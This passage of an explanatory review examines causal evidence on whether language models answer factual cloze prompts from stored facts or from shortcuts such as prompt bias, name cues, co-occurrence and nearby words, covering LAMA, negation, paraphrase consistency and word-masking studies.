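# What language models rely on when they answer factual cloze prompts: the causal evidence

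## What a factual cloze prompt tests, and what could produce the answer

A factual cloze prompt is a sentence that states a fact but has a gap where the answer belongs, as in "Dante was born in ___". Researchers give such sentences to language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict words) and check whether the model fills the gap correctly. The method is easy to run, needs no further training and gives a score for comparing models. But the score is hard to interpret, because a model can output "Florence" for several reasons, some of which have little to do with Dante's birth.

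### The LAMA probe

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version of the test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They represent each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For most relations they wrote one template by hand, such as "S was born in O". The prompt fills in the subject and leaves the object blank. They define a model as "knowing" a fact if it can predict the missing object. They regard the score as a lower bound, since a different template might have drawn out a fact that the first one missed. The score can indeed miss facts because of wording, but it can also count correct answers that come from a shortcut, so it is not safely a bound in either direction.

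Most later work uses the part of LAMA drawn from a dataset called T-REx. This part covers 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each. In *T-REx*, Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018) used software to pair 11 million triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with 6.2 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. They assumed that a sentence expresses a database link if it mentions the linked entities. The project page for *T-REx* (2018) shows a case where this assumption fails. It pairs the triple (Andorra, official language, Catalan) with the opening sentence of the article on Andorra, where "Catalan" only labels the Catalan form of the country's name. Such errors are probably uncommon, as Petroni and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97.8% for the pairing. But even when a sentence doesn't state the fact, training on it exposes a model to "Andorra" and "Catalan" close together.

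A masked language model such as BERT learns by restoring words hidden at random positions in text. It fills a gap by reading the text on both sides and assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. An autoregressive language model such as GPT or Llama predicts the next token from the preceding text alone, so the gap has to come at the end. LAMA tests autoregressive models only on sentences of that form, as *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) points out.

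LAMA also accepts only single-token answers. For RoBERTa-base, a common model, this rule excludes 63% of the facts in an average relation, according to *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024). *BEAR* instead writes out a complete sentence for each candidate answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu") and takes the highest-scoring sentence as the model's answer. An autoregressive model scores a sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a masked model, the researchers hide each token in turn, together with any later pieces of the same word, and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

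The choice of scoring rule can change a model's score considerably. LAMA's main measure is how often the model's first choice is correct. Some later studies use the reciprocal rank, which is one divided by the position of the correct answer in the model's ranked list. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the larger version of BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the correct answer, a close second. That result scores 0 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second.

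A model's score also depends on which wrong answers it is offered. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a study of English and Persian, one model picked the correct English answer 67.4% of the time against random alternatives and 51.6% against culturally and semantically close ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) finds that small models that almost never produce certain facts unaided still prefer the correct answer to a random one at least half the time. Guessing would also be right half the time, so results near that minimum are weak evidence of knowledge.

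### Rival sources of one answer

For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in ___", the correct city is Honolulu. A model answers by fact recall if its answer comes from a stored association specific to Obama and to birth.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, use this same prompt to illustrate a competing explanation, subject-object co-occurrence. The model may output whichever place most often shares a sentence with Obama in the training text, Chicago in their illustration, regardless of the relation expressed by "born". Another possible explanation is prompt bias, where the phrase "was born in" makes certain answers more likely whoever the sentence is about. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of "Adam Doe was born in", which a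 model might complete with "London" because the phrase and the city so often appear together.

The name in a prompt can also hint at the answer. Saynova and colleagues point out that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" only because the name sounds Swedish. Guessing Obama's birthplace the same way would favour a place in Kenya, which is wrong. Some names contain the answer, as when the prompt asks for the maker of the Apple Watch.

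A model can also get the answer from words close to the gap. The bare Obama prompt has few such words, so this explanation is hard to distinguish from prompt bias in that case. The difference is clearer in a longer sentence. A masked model that sees "Barack Obama was born in ___, Hawaii" could predict Honolulu from "Hawaii" without using the name. An autoregressive model could not, because "Hawaii" comes after the gap.

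Finally, the model may guess, outputting something of the right type, here a place, with little to favour it over other places. Saynova and colleagues detect guesses by rewording the prompt. They count a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases, and as a guess otherwise. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples by hand, so the line between a guess and a weakly held fact is partly a matter of convention.

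These explanations predict different behaviour when part of the prompt changes. In the table, "same" means the model's answer to the original Obama prompt.

| Source of the answer | New subject: "Astrid Lindgren was born in ___" | New relation: "Barack Obama went to law school in ___" | New wording: "The birthplace of Barack Obama is ___" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | Lindgren's birthplace | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Same |
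| Subject-object co-occurrence | The place most often mentioned with Lindgren | Same | Same |
| Prompt bias | Same | Whatever place the new phrase favours | May change |
| Cues in the name | A Swedish place | Same | Same |
| Words close to the gap | Same, if the name is not among them | Likely to change | Likely to change |
| Guesswork | Any place | Any place | Likely to change |

Real models are unlikely to fit just one row. Elazar and colleagues note that a model which attends only to the subject cannot also attend only to the phrase, so if a model does both, it must do them on different prompts. A heuristic (a rule of thumb that ignores part of the prompt) is not always a defect. If the training text never mentions where Enrico Fermi was born, then "Rome", guessed from his Italian name, is about the best answer available. Relying on the name becomes a failing when the text did contain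 the fact. Elazar and colleagues argue that this is the case in their study, because the facts come from a database tied to Wikipedia and the models were trained on Wikipedia.

### Co-occurrence and stored knowledge are not opposites

Knowledge of a fact is hard to separate from co-occurrence, because a language model has only text to learn from and a sentence that states a fact nearly always mentions the subject and object together. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" states the fact and also adds one to the count of sentences in which Obama and Honolulu appear together.

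Li, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the overlap in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* In Wikipedia sentences, they marked the words that express the subject and relation, from which a database could look up the answer, and an equal number of words that co-occur most strongly with the answer. About 44% of the words in the first set were also in the second. Elazar and colleagues note that even the memory of a whole sentence is a kind of co-occurrence, among three things (subject, phrase and object) instead of two.

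It is more useful to ask whether a model's output depends on the subject and the relation together, or on only one of them, than to ask whether the model learned a fact "from co-occurrence", because the answer to the second question is almost always yes. Someone who has learned where Obama was born gives a different answer when asked where he went to law school, whereas a bare association between Obama and Chicago produces "Chicago" for both questions.

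*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) reports an experiment suggesting that this difference is real and has consequences. The researchers invented countries, their capital cities and animals the cities were famous for, then further trained existing models on one of two kinds of text. The first stated each fact plainly, in ten wordings. The second linked country and capital only indirectly, by saying, in effect, that London is red, Paris is green and Rome is blue, and that the capital of France is green. This meant that no city appeared with the country more often than the others did.

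They then compared two ratios. The first is the probability of the correct city divided by that of a random other city. The second is the probability of the correct city after a prompt like "The capital city of France is" divided by its probability after "The capital city of France is not", though the real test used the invented names. Models trained on plain statements gave the correct city a much higher probability than the random one, but adding "not" barely changed that probability. After training on the indirect text, both ratios were high. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered every direct question correctly after either kind of training. On questions that chained two facts, such as which animal the capital of a given country is famous for, it scored 38.8% after the plain text and 92.5% after the indirect text.

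This is good evidence that a model can answer a direct question correctly from a shallow association. It is less clear how far the result applies to facts learned during a model's original training, since the experiment used only 20 pairs of facts. The indirect passages may also train the model to combine statements, which the harder questions test.

### Why accuracy and word counts cannot settle it

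For a fact like (Paris, capital of, France), most of the rival explanations predict the same answer. Elazar and colleagues counted 31,535 sentences in their training text that mention Paris and France, against 3,042 for Paris and Germany. A model that ignored "capital of" and chose the country mentioned more often with Paris would still answer correctly.

Petroni and colleagues saw the problem and included a baseline that always predicts the most common objects for each relation, whatever the subject. It got 22.0% of the T-REx facts right, against 32.3% for BERT's larger version. The gap depends heavily on the kind of relation. Where each subject has its own object, as with capitals, BERT scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%, so the subject clearly mattered. This rules out prompt bias as the main explanation for those relations, but not subject-object co-occurrence. Where many subjects share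 many objects, the scores were 24.3% and 22.0%, so accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the subject mattered. The problem is worse when one answer is much more common than the others. In the relation that places a location on its continent, Wiland and colleagues found that the answer is Antarctica in 72% of cases.

More recent test sets have the same weakness. Saynova and colleagues looked at 1,209 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset often used to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL, an autoregressive model, answers all of them correctly. Their filters flagged 510 as likely to rest on heuristics, and 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model had probably not memorised them. The filters can show only that a shortcut was available, not that the model used it. Still, selecting prompts by accuracy treats them all as examples of fact recall, which is rash.

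Word counts in the training text do track performance. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better when the object appeared more often in its training text, but not when the subject did. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well 38 models recall scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how much the training text covered the topic. In the 16 models used to fit the curve, size and coverage accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall.

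However, this kind of correlation fits both explanations. A model has more chances to store facts about frequent topics, but it also forms stronger loose associations around them. The more famous a person is, the more sentences state their birthplace, and the more sentences mention them alongside that city for other reasons. Fame is a confounder here because it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other.

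### Changing one thing at a time

To get past confounders, researchers intervene: they set one factor to a chosen value and leave the rest as it was. The notation for this is do(X = x). It separates setting from observing. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X equal x. The cases that receive the change are the treatment group, and the comparable cases that do not are the control group. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in outcome between the two conditions:

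ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

Here E stands for the average, 1 for treatment and 0 for control. (Elazar and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, but they read a positive value as a positive effect, which matches the order above.)

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model's answers depend on the subject's name. The treatment is to show the name, the control is to hide it, and the outcome is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer. In one prompt, hiding the name moves the answer from first place to second, a difference of 0.5. In another, the answer stays in second place, a difference of zero. In a third, it falls from first place to below the hundredth, which Li and colleagues score as zero, so the difference is 1. The average treatment effect (ATE) over these three invented prompts is 0.5, although the effect of hiding the name ranged from none to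 the largest possible drop.

In most sciences, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. For example, a patient either takes a drug or does not. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem with a trained language model, because they can run the same network on both versions of a prompt. But they still have to train another model to see what a different training text would have produced.

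When each case can have only one outcome, researchers usually assign the treatment at random. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) explains that this ideally makes the treatment the only difference between the groups. For example, a researcher could invent a hundred people, toss a coin for each, and add sentences to the training data about the birthplaces of those whose coins land heads. Who gets the extra sentences would then not depend on fame. When retraining is too expensive, researchers can instead use the backdoor formula to adjust existing data for confounders, provided they have measured all the confounders that matter.

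Even a randomised experiment needs a precisely defined treatment. Feder and colleagues give the example of an online forum that tests the effect of a user icon without recording its colour. If red and blue icons have different effects, the measured effect mixes the two. "Removing the subject" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could mean blanking out the name, deleting it or replacing it with another name, and the model may respond differently to each.

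Researchers study factual cloze prompts with four kinds of intervention. They rewrite the prompt, such as by swapping the subject or the relation. They hide selected input words in a longer sentence and see how far the correct answer falls. They change the training text and train again. They also alter the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. Causal tracing, for example, damages the input and then restores activations one at a time to see which bring the answer back. Only changing the training text can show how a model came to respond as it does, while the other three interventions show what a finished model responds to. If Honolulu is no longer the top answer when the name "Obama" is hidden, the answer depended on the name, but the model may have learned that dependence from sentences about his birth or his holidays.

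## Rewriting the prompt: tests with changed names, wording and context

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest of these interventions to run, because it doesn't require the training text or access to the model's internals. Researchers change the name, the phrase around it or the text before it, and check whether the answer changes as it should if the model is recalling a fact. The best-known tests date from 2019 to 2022 and used BERT and models of similar size, which are tiny by 2026 standards. Current models still show several of the same weaknesses, though newer tests suggest a different reason for many of their wrong answers.

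### Names that give the answer away

BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) argues that the second answer casts doubt on the first, since BERT may have relied on the name both times.

To measure how much such guessing contributes, the researchers removed questions with helpful names from LAMA. They first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then used BERT to find revealing personal names. For each part of a name, they had BERT complete a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and they deleted the question if its correct answer was among BERT's top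 three. This second filter removed 58% of the questions about native languages. The remaining set is called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". Saynova and colleagues later used this kind of filter in their PrISM datasets.

The smaller version of BERT got 29.2% of the original questions right, 22.3% of those left after the first deletion and 20.2% of those left after both. Most of this drop probably came from losing the clues in the names, rather than from the remaining questions being harder for some other reason. As a control, Poerner and colleagues built a variant of BERT that replaces the pieces of a name with a single vector (a list of numbers) for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia. This variant has no access to the name's spelling, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

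The filter deletes a question if the name could give the answer away, even if the model has also stored the fact. BERT may well have stored that Jean Marais spoke French, for example, so the nine-point drop is still not the share of its answers that were guesses.

As with Fermi's birthplace, guessing from a name is reasonable when the model has never seen the fact. Kassner and Schütze (2019) also point out in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* that LAMA gives a model no way to decline. But BERT probably had better evidence about Ceccaldi. The variant without spelling answered "French" for him, using a vector learned from Wikipedia, which was also part of BERT's training text. However, that vector may reflect a loose association with French films rather than any statement about his native language.

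### Answers that come from the phrase

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested BERT-large for prompt bias. They built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but made each answer within a relation equally common. The five most common answers to a relation cover 48% of its questions on average in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. A model that answered from facts would therefore spread its answers much more evenly on WIKI-UNI, but BERT's five most frequent answers still made up 52% of its predictions there, compared with 58% on LAMA. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

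The researchers also hid the subject, leaving prompts like "___ was born in ___", so that BERT's prediction for the second gap could reflect only the phrase. They compared the distribution of these predictions with that of BERT's answers to the complete WIKI-UNI prompts. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT mostly does "guided guessing", in which the phrase determines a set of likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice.

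This is good evidence of prompt bias, but it doesn't show that the subject is unimportant. A model that always gave the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT must have used the names a good deal to reach 16.5%. Some of the fall in accuracy may also be unrelated to the phrase, because making all answers equally frequent gives more weight to obscure places, which BERT probably knows less about.

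Prompt bias helps to explain why some odd prompts do well. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, "x used to work in y" scored 11.0% on LAMA, while "x was born in y" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about the wrong relation, but the answers it tends to produce happen to match LAMA's correct answers better. Cao and colleagues measured the match with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Across all relations, prompts found by automatic search had a lower divergence than handwritten ones (10.27 against 12.27) and a higher accuracy (40.4% against 30.4%). *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, also allows that some improved prompts may retrieve facts better because they resemble the sentences the model trained on.

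Adding text to the prompt can similarly mislead researchers. When Cao and colleagues put an example such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before the prompt, BERT became better at giving an answer of the right type, but not at choosing the correct answer within that type. Adding a relevant passage helped mainly when it contained the answer or enough information for BERT to reconstruct it.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of the phrase with vectors that need not correspond to real words. The method adjusts these vectors using up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in LAMA, and leaves BERT unchanged. The smaller version of BERT scored 48.6% with these prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. One possible explanation is that BERT had stored many facts that the handwritten prompts missed.

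But a trained prompt can also learn patterns in the facts used to train it. For example, subjects with "football" in their name are usually members of FIFA. A simple classifier that counted words in those training facts, without a language model, got 24.6% of LAMA right, including 62.0% of its prompts about manufacturers. OptiPrompt also drew some correct answers from a network with random parameters, which had not been trained on any text.

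Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into easy facts, which at least one of three models could predict from the training facts alone, and hard facts, which none of them could. OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the easy facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. So better prompts probably uncover some stored facts, but much of the overall gain comes from what the prompts learned in training. The researchers add that some hard facts may be predictable from the training facts in ways they did not try, and that their analysis cannot identify the strategy behind any particular answer.

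### How far association alone can go

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, kept the subject of the prompt and dropped the phrase that states the relation. They used fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and gives similar vectors to words used in similar surroundings. For "Paris is the capital of ___", they picked the candidate answer whose vector was closest to the vector for "Paris", without using the words "capital of".

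FastText scored 41.2% on LAMA, against 39.6% for the smaller version of BERT choosing from the same candidates. On LAMA-UHN, fastText scored 33.4% and BERT scored 30.7%. FastText also beat a multilingual version of BERT in nine other languages, given a large enough vocabulary.

This comparison gives fastText some help. The candidates were all the objects of the relation in question, so the list restricted the answer to countries, a restriction that BERT can usually infer from the phrase but fastText cannot. FastText also needed a vocabulary of a million entries. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 word pieces, it scored 26.9%.

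The result shows that association between subject and object is enough to match BERT's score, but not that BERT works this way. BERT and fastText seem to work differently. For an average relation with 151 possible answers, BERT gave 85 different answers and fastText gave 119. When the researchers removed questions with the most common answer for each relation, BERT's score fell to 35.7% and fastText's rose to 42.5%. BERT's score seems to depend more than fastText's on answers the model gives often, as one would expect from prompt bias.

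### Negation and distracting words

Adding "not" to a prompt tests whether a model uses the relation. Kassner and Schütze negated the prompts in LAMA and counted how often the top answer stayed the same. For relations in which many subjects share an object, such as place of birth, the larger version of BERT repeated its answer in 45.0% of cases, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so in 89.4%. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". The researchers conclude that the models mostly predict words that co-occur with the subject and ignore the negation.

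Negated prompts are awkward to score, though, because almost any other answer makes them true. For "The capital of X is not ___", BERT's top predictions included "listed" and "known", which are sensible answers. Negated statements are also rare in ordinary text. To test whether this was the problem, Kassner and Schütze trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It learned about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only about 20% of new ones right, whether positive or negative. More negated sentences were therefore not enough, at least in this small artificial setting.

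Current models still often give the same answer when a question is negated. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, using only questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Averaged over several benchmarks, the models repeated their original answer for 37% to 71% of the negated questions, depending on the model. On PopQA, a set of questions about factual associations, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 45% and Claude Sonnet 5 for 34%.

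The open models were more likely to repeat an answer after "not" was added to the prompt when they were more confident in it. This weakens the older inference that a model that ignores "not" doesn't know the fact. If confidence roughly reflects how strongly a model has stored a fact, models may ignore "not" most often on the facts they have stored well.

Negation may affect a model's scores even when the model gets the answer wrong. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and compared the scores of two possible answers. The models preferred the correct answer in 92–97% of the prompts without "not", but in only 45–58% of those with it. Yet in 95–98% of cases, adding "not" shifted the balance between the two answers in the right direction. The shift was often too small to change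 which answer scored higher, so a test that records only the top answer would miss it.

Kassner and Schütze also put a distracting word, which they call a misprime, in front of the prompt. BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They used only questions that the larger version of BERT had answered correctly without the misprime, so its accuracy started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell.

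| Distracting text | Example before "Munich is located in ___" | Fall, relations where many subjects share an object | Fall, places of birth (separate dataset) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Correct answer to another question about the same relation | "Somalia?" | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| Wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same wrong answer, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?" and remarks like "Good to know." | 41.2 | 98.4 |

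These large drops show that BERT will often repeat a plausible word added to the prompt. An ordinary LAMA prompt contains no such word, so this tendency cannot explain how BERT answered the original question correctly.

In any test that rewrites a prompt, a changed answer shows that the model is sensitive to a cue, but not how much its ordinary answers depend on that cue. To measure that dependence, we would also need to know how often ordinary prompts contain the cue and how often the model would have been right without it. Tests of name cues come closer to measuring it than tests of misprimes do, because every ordinary prompt contains a name.

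### Rewording the same fact

If a model has stored a fact, it should give the same answer to "*Homeland* premiered on ___" and "*Homeland* originally aired on ___". Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built the ParaRel dataset to test this in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It contains 328 phrases, written or checked by experts, for 38 relations. They measured consistency on the 31 relations where each subject has only one correct object.

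Consistency here is the percentage of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If a model answers "Showtime" to three wordings and "NBC" to a fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so the consistency for that fact is 50%.

The larger version of BERT had a consistency of 61.1%, even though it only had to choose among the possible objects of each relation. It got 48.1% of facts right with LAMA's original wording, but got only 29.5% right with every one of the wordings. For example, it correctly predicted that the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam, but completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with Madagascar. Consistency ranged from 92% for "capital of" to 44% for "owned by".

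Inconsistency is a sign that the wording influences the answer, but consistency is weak evidence of fact recall. A baseline that always gives the most common object is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. The fastText method would also be perfectly consistent, because it never receives the wording. Still, BERT was more consistent on facts that it got right with at least one wording (65.2%) than on the rest (48.1%), so consistency has some relation to knowledge.

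Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks and tested 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Models also often got a question right in at least one wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models chose at least two different answers across paraphrases in 15–30% of cases. *RoParQ* (2025) finds that larger models tend to be more consistent, though not fully so. These figures are not directly comparable with ParaRel's because the tasks and measures differ.

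### Correcting comparisons between models

Wording also matters when researchers use prompts to decide which of two models knows more. In *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022) use a causal diagram to study how the choice of model affects the test score. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects, and its 11 variables include the training text, the model, the prompt, the names in the test and the score.

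The difficulty is that the model and the test have common causes. For example, people's habits of phrasing shape both the text a model trains on and the prompt that a researcher writes:

model ← training text ← habits of phrasing → prompt → score

This is a backdoor path, a route from the model to the score that starts with an arrow pointing into the model. It can make one model look more knowledgeable than another only because the prompt happens to suit it. The researchers find three such paths and name a bias after each.

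| Bias | What connects the model to the test | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt preference | Habits of phrasing shape the training text and the prompt | On "languages spoken", BERT's larger version scored anywhere from 3.9% to 65.4% with prompts of the same meaning |
| Instance verbalization | Naming habits shape the training text and the names in the test | BERT gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America"; on average, each of four models kept its answer under different names for fewer than 40% of facts |
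| Sample disparity | The test facts may come from text that only some of the models trained on | BERT's lead over GPT-2 (smallest versions) shrank from 20 to 13 points after both trained further on the same LAMA-related sentences |

To block these paths, Cao and colleagues average over prompts and names:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) · P(E | m, r, p, x)

Here E is the score, M the model, R the relation, p a prompt and x a way of naming the subject and object. P(p, x) is the weight given to each combination. Nobody can list every valid prompt and name, so the researchers draw a sample and weight all combinations equally. The correction therefore means testing each model with several wordings and names and averaging the scores.

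They checked the correction by ranking eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most common ranking of all eight models appeared in only 5.5% of runs when the prompt and name were chosen randomly each time, and in 68.5% with averaging.

Averaging over prompts with different wordings and names makes comparisons between models much more stable, which is a good reason to use several prompts. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. If a model favours "London" under every wording, averaging will not remove that preference. Averaging over names also probably does not deal with sample disparity in the sense most readers would want, because a model trained on Wikipedia will still do better on facts from Wikipedia, however the test names them. Finally, averaging corrects the ranking of models, so it cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

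### Facts that a model has stored but fails to produce

A model can give a wrong answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these two cases. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To decide whether a model has encoded a fact, the researchers recreate the conditions in which the model probably learned it. They show the model the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer and ask it to continue. In a second version, they keep the earlier sentences but replace the unfinished one with a question. The model responds eight times to each version, and another language model grades the responses. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version are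 correct. The models must answer without "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps first), which makes them less likely to work out an answer they had not stored.

The standard for knowing a fact is higher. The model has to answer four questions without the passage, again getting more than half of the gradable responses right on each. Two are different wordings of a question in the direction of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?"), and two are different wordings of the reverse question ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

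By these definitions, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Yet frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. Smaller models were missing many more facts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but the difference nearly disappeared when they could pick the answer from a list.

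Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the choice of definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to have encoded a fact, but all four to know it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would count as having encoded 99% of facts but knowing only 66%. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect.

The results for thinking are harder to dismiss because the models answered the same four questions with and without it. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those it had not encoded. This difference suggests that the encoding test does at least partly measure what a model has stored.

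Calderon and colleagues also report that phrasing "is not a factor". They ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones, and found no significant differences. Despite the apparent conflict, this result and those of the rewording studies can both be right, because the tests compare success rates over many facts and could miss changes on individual questions that cancel out. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports this pattern: overall accuracy is fairly stable while individual answers change. Taking a majority over eight responses also hides some of the variation that a single response would show.

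These findings make some older conclusions less secure. The larger version of BERT failed on about a third of ParaRel's facts under every wording, and Elazar and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had not stored a large part of them. That may well be true for a model as small as BERT. But failing several short prompts is weak evidence that a fact is missing if the model might still have completed the original passage.

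A model can also encode a fact in this sense without recalling it as defined here. It may complete a Wikipedia passage because it has memorised the wording, or because the passage narrows down the possible answers, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Even correct answers to all four questions could come from subject-object co-occurrence, since a strong association between Oasis and the Boardwalk would produce the right answer in both directions. Ruling this out would require keeping the subject and changing the relation, for instance by asking where Oasis played their last gig.

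## Masking words in the input: which words the answer depends on

A short prompt such as "Dante was born in ___" gives a model little information besides the subject and the relation. An encyclopedia sentence gives much more, since dates, professions, other place names and grammar can all narrow down a missing word. To find out which words matter, Li and colleagues masked some of them in 4.8 million Wikipedia sentences. They concluded that masked language models depend most on the words next to the gap and least on the words that state the fact. The claim about nearby words is well supported, at least for long sentences, but the claim about the words that state the fact is much less secure.

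### Four groups of words

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence about Columbus, hiding the date of his death: "Columbus born between 25 August and 31 October 1451, died ___ was an Italian explorer." They then compare four groups of the remaining words.

| Group | How the researchers choose the words | Words in the Columbus sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-dependent | They express the subject and the relation | "Columbus", "died" |
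| Positionally close | They stand nearest to the gap | "died", "was" |
| Highly co-occurring | They have the strongest statistical association with the answer | "Columbus", "explorer" |
| Random | By chance | Any two, such as "October" and "Italian" |

The knowledge-dependent words must be enough to look up the answer in Wikidata, and Wikidata must list only one answer. "Columbus" and "died" meet this condition because a person has only one date of death. If a sentence contains several sets of words that each determine the answer, the researchers hide them all. They give the other three groups the same number of words, so that no group has a bigger effect just because it is larger.

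To choose the highly co-occurring words, they use pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word appears alongside the answer with how often it appears in general:

PMI(w, o) = log [P(w | o) / P(w)]

Here P(w) is the share of all Wikipedia sentences that contain the word w, and P(w | o) is the share among sentences that contain the answer o. (Li and colleagues leave out the logarithm, which doesn't affect the ranking.) In an invented example, suppose "explorer" appears in 0.01% of all sentences and 10% of those that mention 20 May 1506, which gives a ratio of 1,000. If "was" appears in 30% of all sentences and 40% of those with the date, its ratio is about 1.3. "Explorer" ranks far above "was", even though "was" appears with the date four times as often.

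When the answer is rare, PMI can rank words mostly by how rare they are. If only one sentence in Wikipedia contained the date, P(w | o) would be 1 for every word in that sentence, and the rarest words would rank first. Those are often names, including the subject's. This may be one reason the highly co-occurring group shares so many words with the knowledge-dependent group.

The four groups of words don't cleanly separate the competing explanations of a correct answer. Hiding "Columbus" and "died" would disrupt both fact recall and a simple association between Columbus and the date. A large effect from hiding the knowledge-dependent words would therefore fit both explanations, and a small effect would count against both. So a larger effect from hiding the highly co-occurring words would not favour subject-object co-occurrence over fact recall.

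### From ranks to an average effect

For each sentence, Li and colleagues first hide only the object and record the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, counting it as zero if the answer ranks below 100th. They then hide one of the four groups of words as well and record the reciprocal rank again. The group's effect is the first value minus the second. They average this over all sentences to get an average treatment effect, which they call the model's "dependence" on that kind of word.

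The table works through two sentences with invented ranks.

| Words hidden besides the object | Sentence A: rank | Effect | Sentence B: rank | Effect | Average effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | – | 2 | – | – |
| Knowledge-dependent | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
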